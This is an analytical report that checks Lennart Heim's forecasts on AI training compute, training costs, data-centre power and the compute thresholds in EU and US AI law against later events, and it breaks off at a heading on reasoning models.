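# Lennart Heim's forecasts on AI computing power, regulatory thresholds and chip export controls, checked against events

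## Who Lennart Heim is and how his forecasts can be checked

Lennart Heim researches compute, meaning the computing power used to train and run AI systems and the chips that supply it. Since 2021 he has written about how fast the compute behind the largest AI models grows, whether governments can regulate AI through compute, and how US limits on chip sales affect China's AI industry. Many of these texts contain predictions, and enough time has passed to check a good number of them against events. He also advises governments and AI companies, so some of his claims concern the kind of policy he was arguing for.

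Heim studied at ETH Zürich and RWTH Aachen, concentrating on computer engineering, and did research on running machine-learning models on devices with very limited resources. He entered AI policy with a four-part series, *Transformative AI and Compute* (2021), which he wrote alone during a summer fellowship at the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative and posted online under the username "lennart". He spent roughly 300 hours on it and described the result as somewhere between exploratory and his best guess. He said he was more confident in his views on hardware engineering than in his views on what hardware trends meant for AI progress, which is the subject of most of his later forecasts.

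Heim then co-founded Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on how developers train AI models, and worked there as a researcher. He led the work on compute governance at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a policy research institute, according to *Lennart Heim*, his author page at the legal publication Lawfare. He then moved to RAND, an American think tank, where he ran the compute team of its Center on AI, Security, and Technology and taught AI policy. He was still at RAND on 13 August 2025, when Schneider interviewed him about chip sales to China (*H20s to China + 15% with Chris Miller and Lennart*, 2025). He has since left and works as an independent researcher in Washington, DC. He remains an adjunct fellow at GovAI, although GovAI's page on him still lists his RAND post.

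### Measuring compute

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, an arithmetic step such as an addition or a multiplication. A count of FLOP measures an amount of work, while FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, measures the speed of a chip or a cluster of chips. People often confuse the two, so one forum post, *Avoid the abbreviation "FLOPs"*, recommends dropping the ambiguous plural. Rules for AI models are based on the FLOP in a training run, while rules for chip exports are based on what a chip can do per second.

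Training compute is the total FLOP that go into training a model. Few developers publish the figure, so outsiders work it out. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating training compute of Deep Learning models*, described two ways of doing so. One starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × training time

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that it reaches in practice. It stays well below 100 per cent because chips wait for data from memory and from each other, and because developers cannot split every task evenly among thousands of chips. In its version of the method, Epoch AI suggests assuming 30 per cent for large language models when nothing better is known. Its documentation gives a typical range of 30 to 50 per cent for large training runs.

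One example is a 90-day run on a cluster of 10,000 H100s, data-centre chips made by the American company Nvidia. Each chip peaks at about 989 trillion FLOP/s in a 16-bit number format, according to the arithmetic in the technical note *peak FLOPS*. At 40 per cent utilisation, the cluster performs about 4 × 10^18 operations a second. Over 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, that comes to roughly 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP. But an outsider has to guess the utilisation. At 30 per cent the total is 2.3 × 10^25, and at 50 per cent it is 3.8 × 10^25, about two thirds higher.

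The other way to estimate training compute starts from the model and helps when a developer discloses the model's size but not the hardware used to train it. Passing one text fragment forward through a typical language model takes about two operations for each parameter (a number that training adjusts). The backward pass, which works out how to correct the parameters, takes about four. Training compute is therefore roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of text fragments processed during training.

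In his 2021 series, Heim used 45 AI systems dated between 2012 and mid-2021 to estimate that the training compute of leading models doubled every 6.2 months. OpenAI had put the figure at 3.4 months in 2018. Over five years, compute would grow about 800-fold at Heim's rate and about 200,000-fold at OpenAI's. When a reader asked what explained the gap, Heim supposed that the two analyses used different systems and that growth had also slowed, but he left the question open.

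Epoch AI now tends to state growth per year rather than as a doubling time. The doubling time in months is twelve divided by the base-2 logarithm of the yearly growth factor, so Epoch AI's figure of 4.4 times a year since 2010 corresponds to doubling about every 5.6 months, close to Heim's 2021 figure.

### Why govern AI through compute

Developers need compute, data and algorithms to build a model. Heim argues for regulating compute because chips are physical objects. Anyone with access to data and algorithms can copy them, as he explained in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023). But two people cannot both have the same chip, and only a few firms can make chips.

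In *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, which summarizes a 2024 paper with nineteen authors, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues turned this into four properties. Compute is detectable, since training a leading model takes thousands of chips in buildings that draw a lot of power. It is excludable, meaning a government can keep it from a particular buyer. It is quantifiable, because inspectors can count chips and look up their speeds. And its supply chain is concentrated, with several steps each dominated by a single company. A government could use these properties to see who is training large models, to steer chips towards some uses and away from others, or to enforce rules.

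In the 2023 interview, Heim estimated that fewer than 100 organisations in the world, and probably fewer than 30, were using more than 1,000 chips for months at a time. A regulator would not have to deal with all of them, because most AI developers are cloud companies or rent from one. He proposed a register of everyone holding more than 5,000 chips. A cloud provider can also cut off a customer at any moment, whereas a government would find it much harder to stop someone using a chip that has already left the country.

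The obvious objection is that better algorithms let developers reach a given level of ability with less compute each year, so a rule that catches today's dangerous model may miss its equal a few years later. Robert Wiblin, the host, pressed this hard and imagined such models running on home computers within a decade or two. Heim did not really dispute it. He answered that compute at the frontier was growing faster than algorithms were reducing the need for it, so the best-funded developers would stay ahead, and that governing compute would gain time. Heim and colleagues also conceded that a specialised model could be dangerous with far less training compute. AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, took less than 10^23 FLOP to train, about a hundredth of what models like GPT-4 needed. A rule strict enough to catch a dangerous model of that size would catch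 a great many harmless ones too. Heim and colleagues also worried that a state could use its control of compute against its own citizens.

The case for governing compute includes three forecasts: that leading models will keep needing huge numbers of chips, that few firms will make those chips, and that savings from better algorithms will not overtake the growth in spending.

### Sorting and judging the statements

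Heim's statements about the future are not all of one kind, and an outcome that refutes one kind leaves another untouched.

A projection extends a past trend without any promise that the trend will hold. In 2022, for instance, Heim calculated what the largest training runs would cost if growth continued. If the trend breaks, the projection has missed, but the forecaster may have expected the break. In a prediction, the forecaster commits to an outcome, as Heim did in 2025 when he wrote that China would likely match American models in capability that year.

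Conditional claims are harder to check. Heim and colleagues wrote that as long as scaling keeps producing better models, a small number of actors will probably build the most capable ones. This can be refuted only if scaling keeps producing better models and many actors build the most capable ones anyway. Claims about export controls often take the same form, with "if the government enforces them" as the condition. If enforcement is lax, the claim remains untested, which is fair to Heim but also protects him from being shown wrong. The remedy is to ask whether he expected enforcement and to judge that expectation as a separate prediction.

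The factual beliefs behind Heim's policy recommendations can be checked against events, but whether a recommendation was adopted is not evidence about his foresight. In 2021, for example, he wanted publications to require researchers to disclose how much compute they had used. If journals and conferences had agreed, that would have shown only that the idea was persuasive or that it suited them for other reasons, and their refusal would not count against his foresight. Similarly, a legislature can adopt a rule that an expert recommended, and the rule can then achieve nothing. Heim and colleagues also urged governments to review compute thresholds (amounts of training compute above which a law places duties on a developer) because a fixed number can go out of date fairly quickly. That belief can be checked by looking at whether the numbers did go out of date.

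Some sentences make more than one claim, and each claim has to be checked separately. The 2021 series called the growth in spending on AI hardware unsustainable but allowed that spending could still rise a great deal, with estimates of up to 1 per cent of US GDP. The second claim can be checked against spending figures, but the first is harder to check because it gives no date by which growth should slow.

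Five verdicts cover the cases:

- Borne out: events match the statement, within the error of the available estimates.
- Partly borne out: the direction was right but the size or the timing was wrong, or only one half of a double claim held.
- Failed: events contradict the statement.
- Not yet testable: the date lies in the future, or the condition has not come about.
- Too vague to test: no plausible outcome would contradict the statement.

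Heim gave an example of the last kind in *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, a conversation with the newsletter and podcast ChinaTalk. He said that bigger models may reason better, "though there could be a ceiling somewhere". The claim is sensible, but it can't be proved wrong.

The main texts that contain checkable statements, or the data behind them, are these:

- September 2021: *Transformative AI and Compute*, written alone.
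- February 2022: *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning*, written with colleagues at Epoch AI, a dataset of more than 120 models.
- 2022: the projection of training costs, written alone.
- June 2023: the 80,000 Hours interview, which also covers export controls.
- 2024: *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, with eighteen co-authors.
- 2024: *Training Compute Thresholds*, with Leonie Koessler, on why regulators use training compute to pick out models that may pose risks.
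- January 2025: *Understanding the AI Diffusion Framework*, written alone, on a US plan to ration chip exports by country.
- 2025: *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap*, a commentary for RAND.
- August 2025: the interview on sales to China of the H20, a chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market.

### Limits of the evidence

Several of these texts have more than one author, so it is not always possible to tell which claims are Heim's. The extreme case is the 2024 paper on computing power, which has nineteen authors, several of whom worked at OpenAI. Heim and colleagues warned that no author necessarily endorsed every statement in it. This report attributes claims from such papers to the group, and to Heim himself only where he repeats them in an interview or in something he wrote alone.

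The outcomes are uncertain too. Heim complained in 2021 that developers rarely publish their training compute or spending, and Epoch AI's *Please Report Your Compute* later urged researchers to report their compute routinely. Most still do not, so checking a compute forecast usually means comparing one estimate with another. If compute doubles every six months, an estimate that is wrong by a factor of two shifts the date by only six months, which matters little for a forecast covering several years. The same error matters much more when the question is whether a particular model crossed a legal threshold.

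The best estimates are also not independent of Heim, because they come from Epoch AI, which he co-founded, and rest on a method he helped to write. This could matter for absolute amounts, but it hardly matters for growth rates, because a method that overstates the computing power of every training run by the same proportion leaves the growth rate unchanged.

Finally, Heim seldom attached probabilities to his statements, and without them nobody can calculate a Brier score, the usual measure of forecasting accuracy. The score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), so lower is better. If a forecaster calls something "likely" and it happens, the score is 0.16 if the word meant 60 per cent and 0.01 if it meant 90 per cent. Heim is a Pro Forecaster at INFER, a platform where participants put numbers on their forecasts,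 but his papers and interviews mostly stick to words. Counting hits and misses can't replace a score based on probabilities, because a forecaster who predicts only near-certainties gets almost all of them right.

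## Training compute, cost and power: the projections and the outcome

### The trend behind the forecasts

Heim's forecasts of training compute start from the growth rate that he and his colleagues at Epoch AI measured in *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning*. They estimated the training compute of 123 notable systems built since 1952. Until 2010 it doubled every 21.3 months, close to the pace of Moore's law, the rule that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. From 2010 it doubled every 5.7 months.

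Training compute for the largest models seemed to grow more slowly. From late 2015, starting with DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, big companies trained models with 10 to 100 times as much compute as other models of the time, but compute in this group doubled only every 9.9 months. Heim and his colleagues had just 16 such models and suspected that the slower growth was noise. They were right to doubt the trend. Their line for large models ended at about 8 × 10^23 FLOP in early 2022 and, at the same rate, would have reached 10^25 FLOP at the start of 2025. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, had already used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, according to Epoch AI.

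### The 2022 projection

In *Projecting compute trends* (2022), written for Epoch AI, Tamay Besiroglu, Heim and Jaime Sevilla carried the six-month doubling forward. They assumed that it would end at some point, since spending on training cannot outgrow the economy for ever, and that growth would then fall back to doubling about every 20 months. The date of this reversion depended on how fast computing got cheaper, and they gave three scenarios:

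| Time for the cost of computing to fall tenfold | Extra years from specialised chips | Fast growth lasts another | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 years | very few | 8 years | 0.75 |
| 7 years | 3 | 12 years | 0.20 |
| 4 years | 6 | 18 years | 0.05 |

The weights were their best guesses, and they imply an average of 9.3 years, so a reversion around 2031.

They then simulated 10,000 possible paths. Each path drew a reversion date at random and re-estimated the fast and slow growth rates from a random resample of the data. The growth rate at any date was a blend of the two:

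g = g_fast^w × g_slow^(1−w)

The weight w starts at 1 in 2022 and shrinks as the reversion date approaches and passes. The central result for the largest model of 2025 was 10^25.90 FLOP, or 7.9 × 10^25, with a range from 10^25.33 to 10^26.14. For 2030 it was 10^28.67, with a range from 10^26.71 to 10^29.47.

Besiroglu, Heim and Sevilla called these "projections, not predictions" and did not expect them to be especially accurate, partly because Moore's law might break down. A miss would therefore be weak evidence of poor judgement, except where the projection depended on the weights.

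The published formula for the weight contains a slip. With R as the reversion date, it reads:

w = exp(−(t − 2022)² / (2(R − 2022)²))

At the reversion date, when t equals R, the formula gives w = e^(−1/2), or about 0.61, not the 1/2 stated in the accompanying text. The formula w = 2^(−(t − 2022)²/(R − 2022)²) would give 1/2.

The error in the formula has little effect on the 2025 projection. In the eight-year scenario, the printed formula gives exp(−9/128), or 0.93, and the corrected one gives 0.91. The printed values for the 12-year and 18-year scenarios are 0.97 and 0.99. With doubling times of 6 and 20 months, the blended doubling time in the eight-year scenario is 6.5 months as printed and 6.7 as corrected, which changes the projected compute by about 12 per cent over three years. By 2030 the difference in the same scenario grows to a factor of about 2.3, but the published range for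 that year spans a factor of almost 600.

### The largest models since 2025

The table of results is unclear about whether "2025" means the start or the end of the year, and growth is so fast that the verdict depends on which is meant.

According to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), the first model to pass 10^26 FLOP was Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025. The record on 1 January was therefore between GPT-4's 2 × 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. The central projection falls within that interval and the published range covers nearly all of it, so on this reading the projection was borne out.

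At the end of 2025, the record for training compute was held by Grok 4, released in July, which Epoch AI estimates used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is six times the projection's central figure and 3.6 times the top of its range, so on this reading the projection was too low.

The projected 7.9 × 10^25 FLOP probably refers to the start of 2025, not the end. The line for large models ended at 8 × 10^23 FLOP in early 2022, and reaching the projected figure from there takes 6.6 doublings. That is one doubling every 5.4 months over three years, which is close to the trend that the projection extended, but one every 7.2 months over four years, which is too slow. This is a fairly strong inference, but the write-up does not give the starting value to confirm it.

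Another test of the central projection is when it crosses 10^26 FLOP, a figure lawmakers have used as a threshold. The projection rises by 0.55 orders of magnitude a year between 2025 and 2030. If its 2025 value applies to the start of the year, it crosses 10^26 in early March 2025, within weeks of Grok 3's release. If the value applies to the end of the year, it crosses a year too late. The close match in the first case is partly luck, because the estimate for Grok 3 is uncertain.

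Grok 4, at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, then exceeded the projection, which does not reach that level until about June 2026. The projection reaches roughly 10^27 FLOP at the end of 2026, but there is little evidence to check that figure against. In September 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run. Informal estimates for Mythos, a 2026 Anthropic model, are based on the company's chip supply and range from about 5 × 10^26 to 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. If the true record is still 5 × 10^26, the projection is now too high by a factor of two, which is within the error of such estimates. The projection is too low again if a company has used much more compute for a training run without disclosing it.

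The record for training compute can also keep rising while individual companies fall below the trend. Each of OpenAI's earlier GPT models used roughly 100 times the compute of the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* pointed out that another such increase would have required 10^27 FLOP for GPT-5's pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, and that OpenAI did not use that much.

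It is too early to test the projected return to slower growth. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. There are reasons to expect a slowdown around the date to which Besiroglu, Heim and Sevilla gave most weight. According to Epoch AI, longer training runs have supplied about a third of the growth since 2018, and compute could grow more slowly after 2027 when developers stop lengthening them. The online essay *Slowdown After 2028* argues that funding cannot sustain the present pace beyond about 2029 unless AI becomes a transformative commercial success.

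But the 2030 figure could still prove right even if growth slows considerably. Grok 4's training compute already matches the bottom of the 2030 range. From that level, compute needs to grow less than threefold a year to reach the central figure of 10^28.67 FLOP by the start of 2030. That figure also looks physically possible, since Epoch AI calculated that data-centre campuses of 1 to 5 gigawatts (GW) would support training runs of 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 FLOP.

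### What training costs

Heim called the growth in spending unsustainable in *Transformative AI and Compute*. He took his ceiling of 1 per cent of US GDP from Ajeya Cotra, who had compared the most a single actor might spend on a final training run with spending on the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme. He also cited Ryan Carey's estimate that spending would reach such a ceiling 3.5 to 10 years after 2018, or between 2021 and 2028.

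Heim returned to the subject in a post called *This can't go on(?)*. According to Meyer (2024), in *The cost of training AI could soon become too much to bear*, he warned in 2023 that the hardware cost of training one frontier model could in theory exceed US GDP around the mid-2030s. He did not expect anyone to pay that. "At some point you will hit the limits," he told Meyer, adding that a model would have to be very capable to justify spending even 1 per cent of GDP on one run.

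How close the world is to that ceiling depends on whether one counts the cost of a single training run or of a whole data centre. The most expensive run up to July 2026 cost hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Poleg's chart in *The price of the frontier*, which uses Epoch AI's estimates. That is less than 0.01 per cent of US GDP, which is about $31 trillion. Such estimates include the run's energy and the part of the chips' working life that it uses up, but a data centre's owner has to pay for everything at once. Colossus 2, a data centre in Memphis owned by SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), has cost $35.8 billion, or 0.1 per cent of GDP, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026).

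A company's yearly compute bill covers many training runs, as well as experiments and serving users. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Forecasts put the industry's capital spending on AI at around $650 billion for 2026, about 2 per cent of US GDP. But no single developer has all of that capacity. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10 to 15 per cent of the world's AI compute for all its work at the end of 2025.

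Industry-wide spending has passed 1 per cent of GDP, but Heim's ceiling referred to the cost of a single run, which is still hundreds of times below that level. His claim that spending had a lot of room to grow proved correct. The claim that the growth was unsustainable has no date, and growth did not halt in the early part of Carey's window.

Heim's extrapolation to the mid-2030s can't be tested yet, but its growth rate can be compared with costs so far. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) found that the cost of final training runs had grown by a factor of about 3.2 a year. Starting from $500 million in mid-2026, the cost of a single run would at that rate exceed today's US GDP in about 2036, close to Heim's date. But Poleg's chart shows only a tenfold rise since GPT-4, or a doubling each year, which would delay that point to about 2042. The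 most expensive run so far may have cost more than the chart shows, because Epoch AI has cost estimates for only some models. Still, costs seem to have grown more slowly than some in the industry expected. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested in 2023 that models costing over $1 billion would appear in 2024 and that there might be a $10 billion model by 2025.

### Specialised chips

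Heim's 2021 series also considered what kind of chips AI would run on. He borrowed a distinction between a fast lane in computing, where applications with enough demand and a fixed enough workload get chips designed for them, and a slow lane, where the rest use general-purpose processors. He assumed that AI would be in the fast lane, but he was much less sure that it would move to single-purpose chips like those used for mining bitcoin, because AI might be too varied. He expected gains of orders of magnitude if the industry did build chips for one particular AI architecture.

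AI did continue to get specialised chips. Broadcom, which helps Google make its TPU chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, with the combined computing power of 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI. Amazon's New Carlisle data centre in Indiana, which Anthropic uses, runs on Amazon's own Trainium chips.

The large gains are less evident. Those shipments work out at 2.5 H100s per TPU, and the first 110,000 Nvidia processors at Colossus 2 supplied the equivalent of 278,000 H100s, also about 2.5 each. Google's chips therefore match Nvidia's in peak speed, though they may be cheaper to make or run. This doesn't refute Heim, because his condition has not really been met. TPUs are built for the matrix arithmetic common to most AI models, not for one architecture, and Nvidia has redesigned its own processors around the same arithmetic.

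### Power and the largest data centres

Heim co-authored two works in 2025 that extrapolated the physical size of AI computing. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, collected data on 500 systems built since 2019. The speed of the leading systems had doubled every nine months, and their power needs and hardware costs roughly every year. Pilz and colleagues extended these trends from the largest system of March 2025, xAI's original Colossus, which had 200,000 chips. Colossus 2 reached its present size in June 2026 and allows a direct comparison:

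| | Extrapolated for June 2026 | Colossus 2, June 2026 | Extrapolated for June 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power, in H100s | 500,000 | 1,112,000 | 1 million |
| Power | 600 MW | 946 MW, computing hardware only | 1 GW |
| Cost | $14 billion, hardware only | $35.8 billion, whole site | $25 billion, hardware only |

The power and cost rows need adjusting. Pilz and colleagues counted cooling and other overheads in their power figures, and Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) assumes that these add 20 to 40 per cent. Adding them brings Colossus 2 to between 1.1 and 1.3 GW. Pilz and colleagues left the building out of their cost figures, estimating it at about $10 billion per GW. The hardware alone at Colossus 2 cost about $25 billion. After these adjustments, the largest site was about twice the extrapolated size on all three measures and a full year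 ahead. At 40 per cent utilisation, a 90-day run on the whole site would use about 3.4 × 10^27 FLOP, more than three times the 2022 projection for the end of 2026.

The extrapolation was too low partly because it used the growth rate for all leading systems, including slower-growing government ones. Pilz and colleagues noted that using only company systems would give higher values. Construction has also sped up. According to Epoch AI, the record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The extrapolation for 2026 was partly borne out, since it predicted the direction correctly but underestimated the size.

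*AI's Power Requirements Under Exponential Growth*, a RAND paper by Pilz, Mahmood and Heim, estimated that training could demand up to 1 GW at a single location by 2028 and 8 GW by 2030 if trends in training compute persisted, as quoted in TweakTown's *Future AI data center capacity could require 10 gigawatts by 2025*. New Carlisle had 1,037 MW of computing hardware by November 2026, so a site of that size existed more than a year before 2028. However, its owner may divide its capacity among many jobs, and no developer has disclosed a training run that draws 1 GW.

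RAND's figures for the whole industry look too high. RAND projected that if chip supply kept growing exponentially, AI data centres would need an additional 10 GW in 2025, a total of 68 GW by 2027 and 327 GW by 2030. But in January 2026 all the AI chips in the world needed just over 10 GW, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). A later count of chips sold through 2025, in *Largest AI Data Center*, was about a third higher, which would imply 13 or 14 GW. On either count, the increase during 2025 was probably well short of 10 GW.

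It is too early to check the 2027 figure, but recent growth rates allow a rough estimate. Epoch AI found that AI compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, and Pilz and colleagues found that the leading systems did 1.34 times as much work per watt each year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives a rough doubling of power use each year. That would bring the world total to between 40 and 50 GW at the end of 2027, and to 68 GW some time in 2028. A study by the power research institute EPRI and Epoch AI, reported by S&P Global, put American AI power demand at 5 GW in August 2025 and possibly more than 50 GW by 2030. Even if the United States had only half the world's AI capacity by then, 50 GW there would mean about 100 GW worldwide, less than a third of RAND's figure for 2030.

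The forecasts for the largest single site in 2030 agree more closely. Pilz and colleagues extrapolated to 9 GW, 2 million chips and $200 billion of hardware, and Epoch AI expects the largest training runs to draw 4 to 16 GW. Building plans keep pace with the extrapolation for the next two years. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should reach 2.3 GW in the second quarter of 2028, against an extrapolated 2 GW. To reach 9 GW by 2030, the largest site's power would then have to double twice in two years, and no site that Epoch AI tracks is planned to reach 3 GW.

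Pilz and colleagues expected power to be the main obstacle, ahead of chips or money. RAND's *What Is Blocking U.S. Power Expansion for AI* (2026) found that slow permits, queues for grid connections and a shortage of transmission lines were holding back new supply. SpaceXAI got Colossus 2 running quickly by installing gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi. Developers can also split a training run among several sites, as Google DeepMind and OpenAI have reportedly done. If that becomes normal, training compute could reach the level projected in 2022 even if no single site reaches the figures projected for 2030.

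## Compute thresholds in law: what Heim expected and how they have worked

Governments use training compute to decide which AI models need extra oversight. The European Union set its threshold at 10^25 FLOP and the United States set one at 10^26, when the compute used in the largest training runs was growing four- or fivefold a year. Heim defended such thresholds but had reservations that turned out to matter.

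### The case for a threshold

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Heim and Koessler argued that training compute was then the most suitable measure for finding general-purpose models that might cause large-scale harm. More training compute lowers a model's loss, which is its error on a task such as predicting the next piece of text. Models with lower loss tend to be more capable, and more capable models can do more damage if they fail or someone misuses them. None of these correlations is perfect, so Heim and Koessler called training compute a very crude proxy for risk.

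The advantages of using compute as the threshold are mostly practical. A developer can calculate the compute of a training run before starting it, and a cloud provider can confirm the figure without seeing the code or the data. Compute also tracks cost, so a high threshold spares universities and small firms. At the rental prices Heim and Koessler assumed, a run of 10^25 FLOP cost about $7 million and one of 10^26 about $70 million. A developer who cuts compute to escape the rule normally ends up with a weaker model. Tests of dangerous abilities come closer to measuring risk, but nobody can run them before the model exists, and a company can pick the tests that suit it.

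Heim and Koessler therefore wanted the threshold to be only an initial filter. They proposed that a developer who crosses it should have to notify the regulator, test the model and assess its risks. The results would then determine which safeguards the developer must keep. Precautions such as strong cybersecurity could apply from the start, as long as the developer could drop them if the model proved harmless. They thought most AI rules should not depend on compute, since a hiring tool can discriminate whatever its size.

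They also expected that regulators would very likely have to update any threshold. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, but also a reason to raise it, because more small developers come under the rule and the regulator has more models to check. Another reason to raise it is that society may learn to cope with abilities that once seemed dangerous.

### Cheaper training: the access and performance effects

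Heim had worked on the problem of better algorithms a year earlier. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, described a model's performance p as a function of the money i spent on training compute:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here f_h converts dollars into operations and improves with better hardware, while f_a converts operations into performance and improves with better algorithms. As they improve, a given level of performance costs less and more actors can afford it, which is called the access effect. For example, training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. A given budget also buys more performance. This is called the performance effect, and it helps the richest developers too.

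If both effects operate, dangerous capabilities should appear first in the models of the biggest spenders and reach everyone else later. A regulator who watches the biggest spenders gets early warning of those capabilities but can't stop them from spreading. Pilz and colleagues named some exceptions. Small developers catch up when performance reaches a ceiling, and nobody needs to pay for training if a leading company publishes its model's parameters. In biology, attackers might keep the advantage even against defenders with better models.

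The argument includes no figure for how long the warning lasts, so a short gap would not refute it. It would be wrong only if small spenders reached new capabilities first. In benchmark data from *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026), models with more training compute scored higher regardless of how much compute they used when answering, so that part of the forecast has held so far.

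### Monitoring the largest users

In the interview with Wiblin and Harris, Heim estimated that probably fewer than 30 organisations were using more than 1,000 chips for months at a time. This is hard to check because nobody keeps a register. The number of such organisations has almost certainly grown since 2023. Using 1,000 H100s for 90 days costs about $4 million at the hourly rate of $1.80 per chip that Heim and Koessler assumed, and many companies can afford that.

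Heim's example of a run worth monitoring was larger, at 5,000 chips for six months. That comes to almost exactly 10^25 FLOP, the threshold the EU later chose, if the chips are A100s (the Nvidia chip that preceded the H100) running at 40 per cent utilisation.

He thought that monitoring might begin with the leading AI companies signing up voluntarily, and that cloud providers might enforce it later. The US government took some steps in this direction. The October 2023 executive order required reports on computing clusters faster than 10^20 operations per second with networking above 100 gigabits per second, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). A cluster that fast needs about 100,000 H100s, twenty times the 5,000 at which Heim wanted registration to start. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies check the identity of foreign customers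 and report those training large models that could help with cyberattacks. The department had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the executive order a year later.

A 2025 study for the European Commission that Heim co-wrote, *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues), found it unclear whether the EU's AI Act gives anyone the authority to make cloud providers check their customers or hand over data. Regulators in both places have relied on what developers tell them, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no independent technical system for checking the reported figures. The enforcement Heim described has not happened, but he said only that one could imagine it, which is too vague to count as a failed prediction.

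To find out how long governing compute could work, Wiblin asked when someone could train GPT-4 for $100,000 instead of $100 million. Heim assumed that algorithms halve the compute needed every year and that the price of compute halves every two years, and answered seven to eight years. Those assumptions give 6.6 years, because a thousandfold fall takes about ten halvings and the two trends together produce one and a half halvings a year. He then said it would probably take longer, because developers had stopped publishing their methods, the memory on chips was growing more slowly than their speed, and the rate for algorithms came from image recognition and might not carry over to language models.

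The phrase "a five- or 10-year era" was Wiblin's. Heim said compute governance "buys us a couple of more years", then added "more than this 10, 20, 30", which is too unclear to treat as a date. His calculation points to 2030 or 2031 and can't be tested yet.

### The thresholds in law

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk (possible large-scale harm) unless its provider shows otherwise. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, based on factors such as its abilities or number of users. Heim and Koessler judged this approach mostly consistent with their idea of using compute as a filter, as long as the detailed rules tied safeguards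 to test results.

These duties began in August 2025. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines kept the 10^25 FLOP threshold and added two more. A model generally counts as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate text, speech, images or video. A company that modifies another company's model generally becomes its provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

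The Commission has been able to enforce the duties only since 2 August 2026. It can inspect models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The duties may apply even to a model kept in-house, according to Andrš (2026) in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*. The EU amended the Act in 2026, but *Beyond Training* (2026), a September survey of such laws, still listed the threshold as 10^25.

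The American threshold lasted only until January 2025, when President Trump revoked the executive order that set it. The order had required developers to tell the government about planned or current training runs above 10^26 FLOP, describe how they protected the resulting models and share the results of safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10^23 FLOP. The first model known to exceed 10^26 FLOP, xAI's Grok 3, came out in February 2025, after the order was revoked, although xAI may have had to report the training run while the order was still in force.

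California and New York then adopted a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, covers developers of models above that threshold and reserves its heaviest duties for those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. New York followed in December with the RAISE Act. At the federal level, an executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The Information reported that in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, so it is unclear whether training compute plays any part.

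### How many models the thresholds catch

In July 2024, Heim and Koessler knew of one model officially reported above 10^25 FLOP, Inflection-2, and a few more that outsiders estimated were also above it, including GPT-4. By spring 2025 there were about 30, according to Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), which forecast between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its powers began. If the unit stays that size, even the low forecast would mean almost three models per staff member.

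The threshold also no longer fits its purpose. The AI Act is aimed at models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, but its threshold is only about one-fiftieth of the compute used in the largest known training run, Grok 4's. As Heim expected, the fixed number needs updating.

Erben and colleagues recommended raising the EU threshold to 10^26 FLOP and reviewing it twice a year, so that regulators could concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. That threshold would also soon be out of date. Epoch AI projected that about 30 notable models would exceed it by the start of 2027 (10 in its low scenario, 80 in its high one) and 235 by 2030. These counts treat a model and its later variants as one, so a regulator who counted each variant would have more models to oversee.

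A threshold that moves with the frontier would avoid this problem. Erben and colleagues suggested setting it at a tenth of the largest known training run, and Epoch AI projected only 11 new models in that range in 2030. But the rule would stop covering older models that are as dangerous as before, and it would not cover new, smaller models with the same abilities. The choice depends on whether regulators want to see what is coming or to cover everything above a given level of danger. Erben and colleagues favoured the first aim, because algorithmic progress makes a fixed level of capability hard to track.

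### Reasoning models and other gaps

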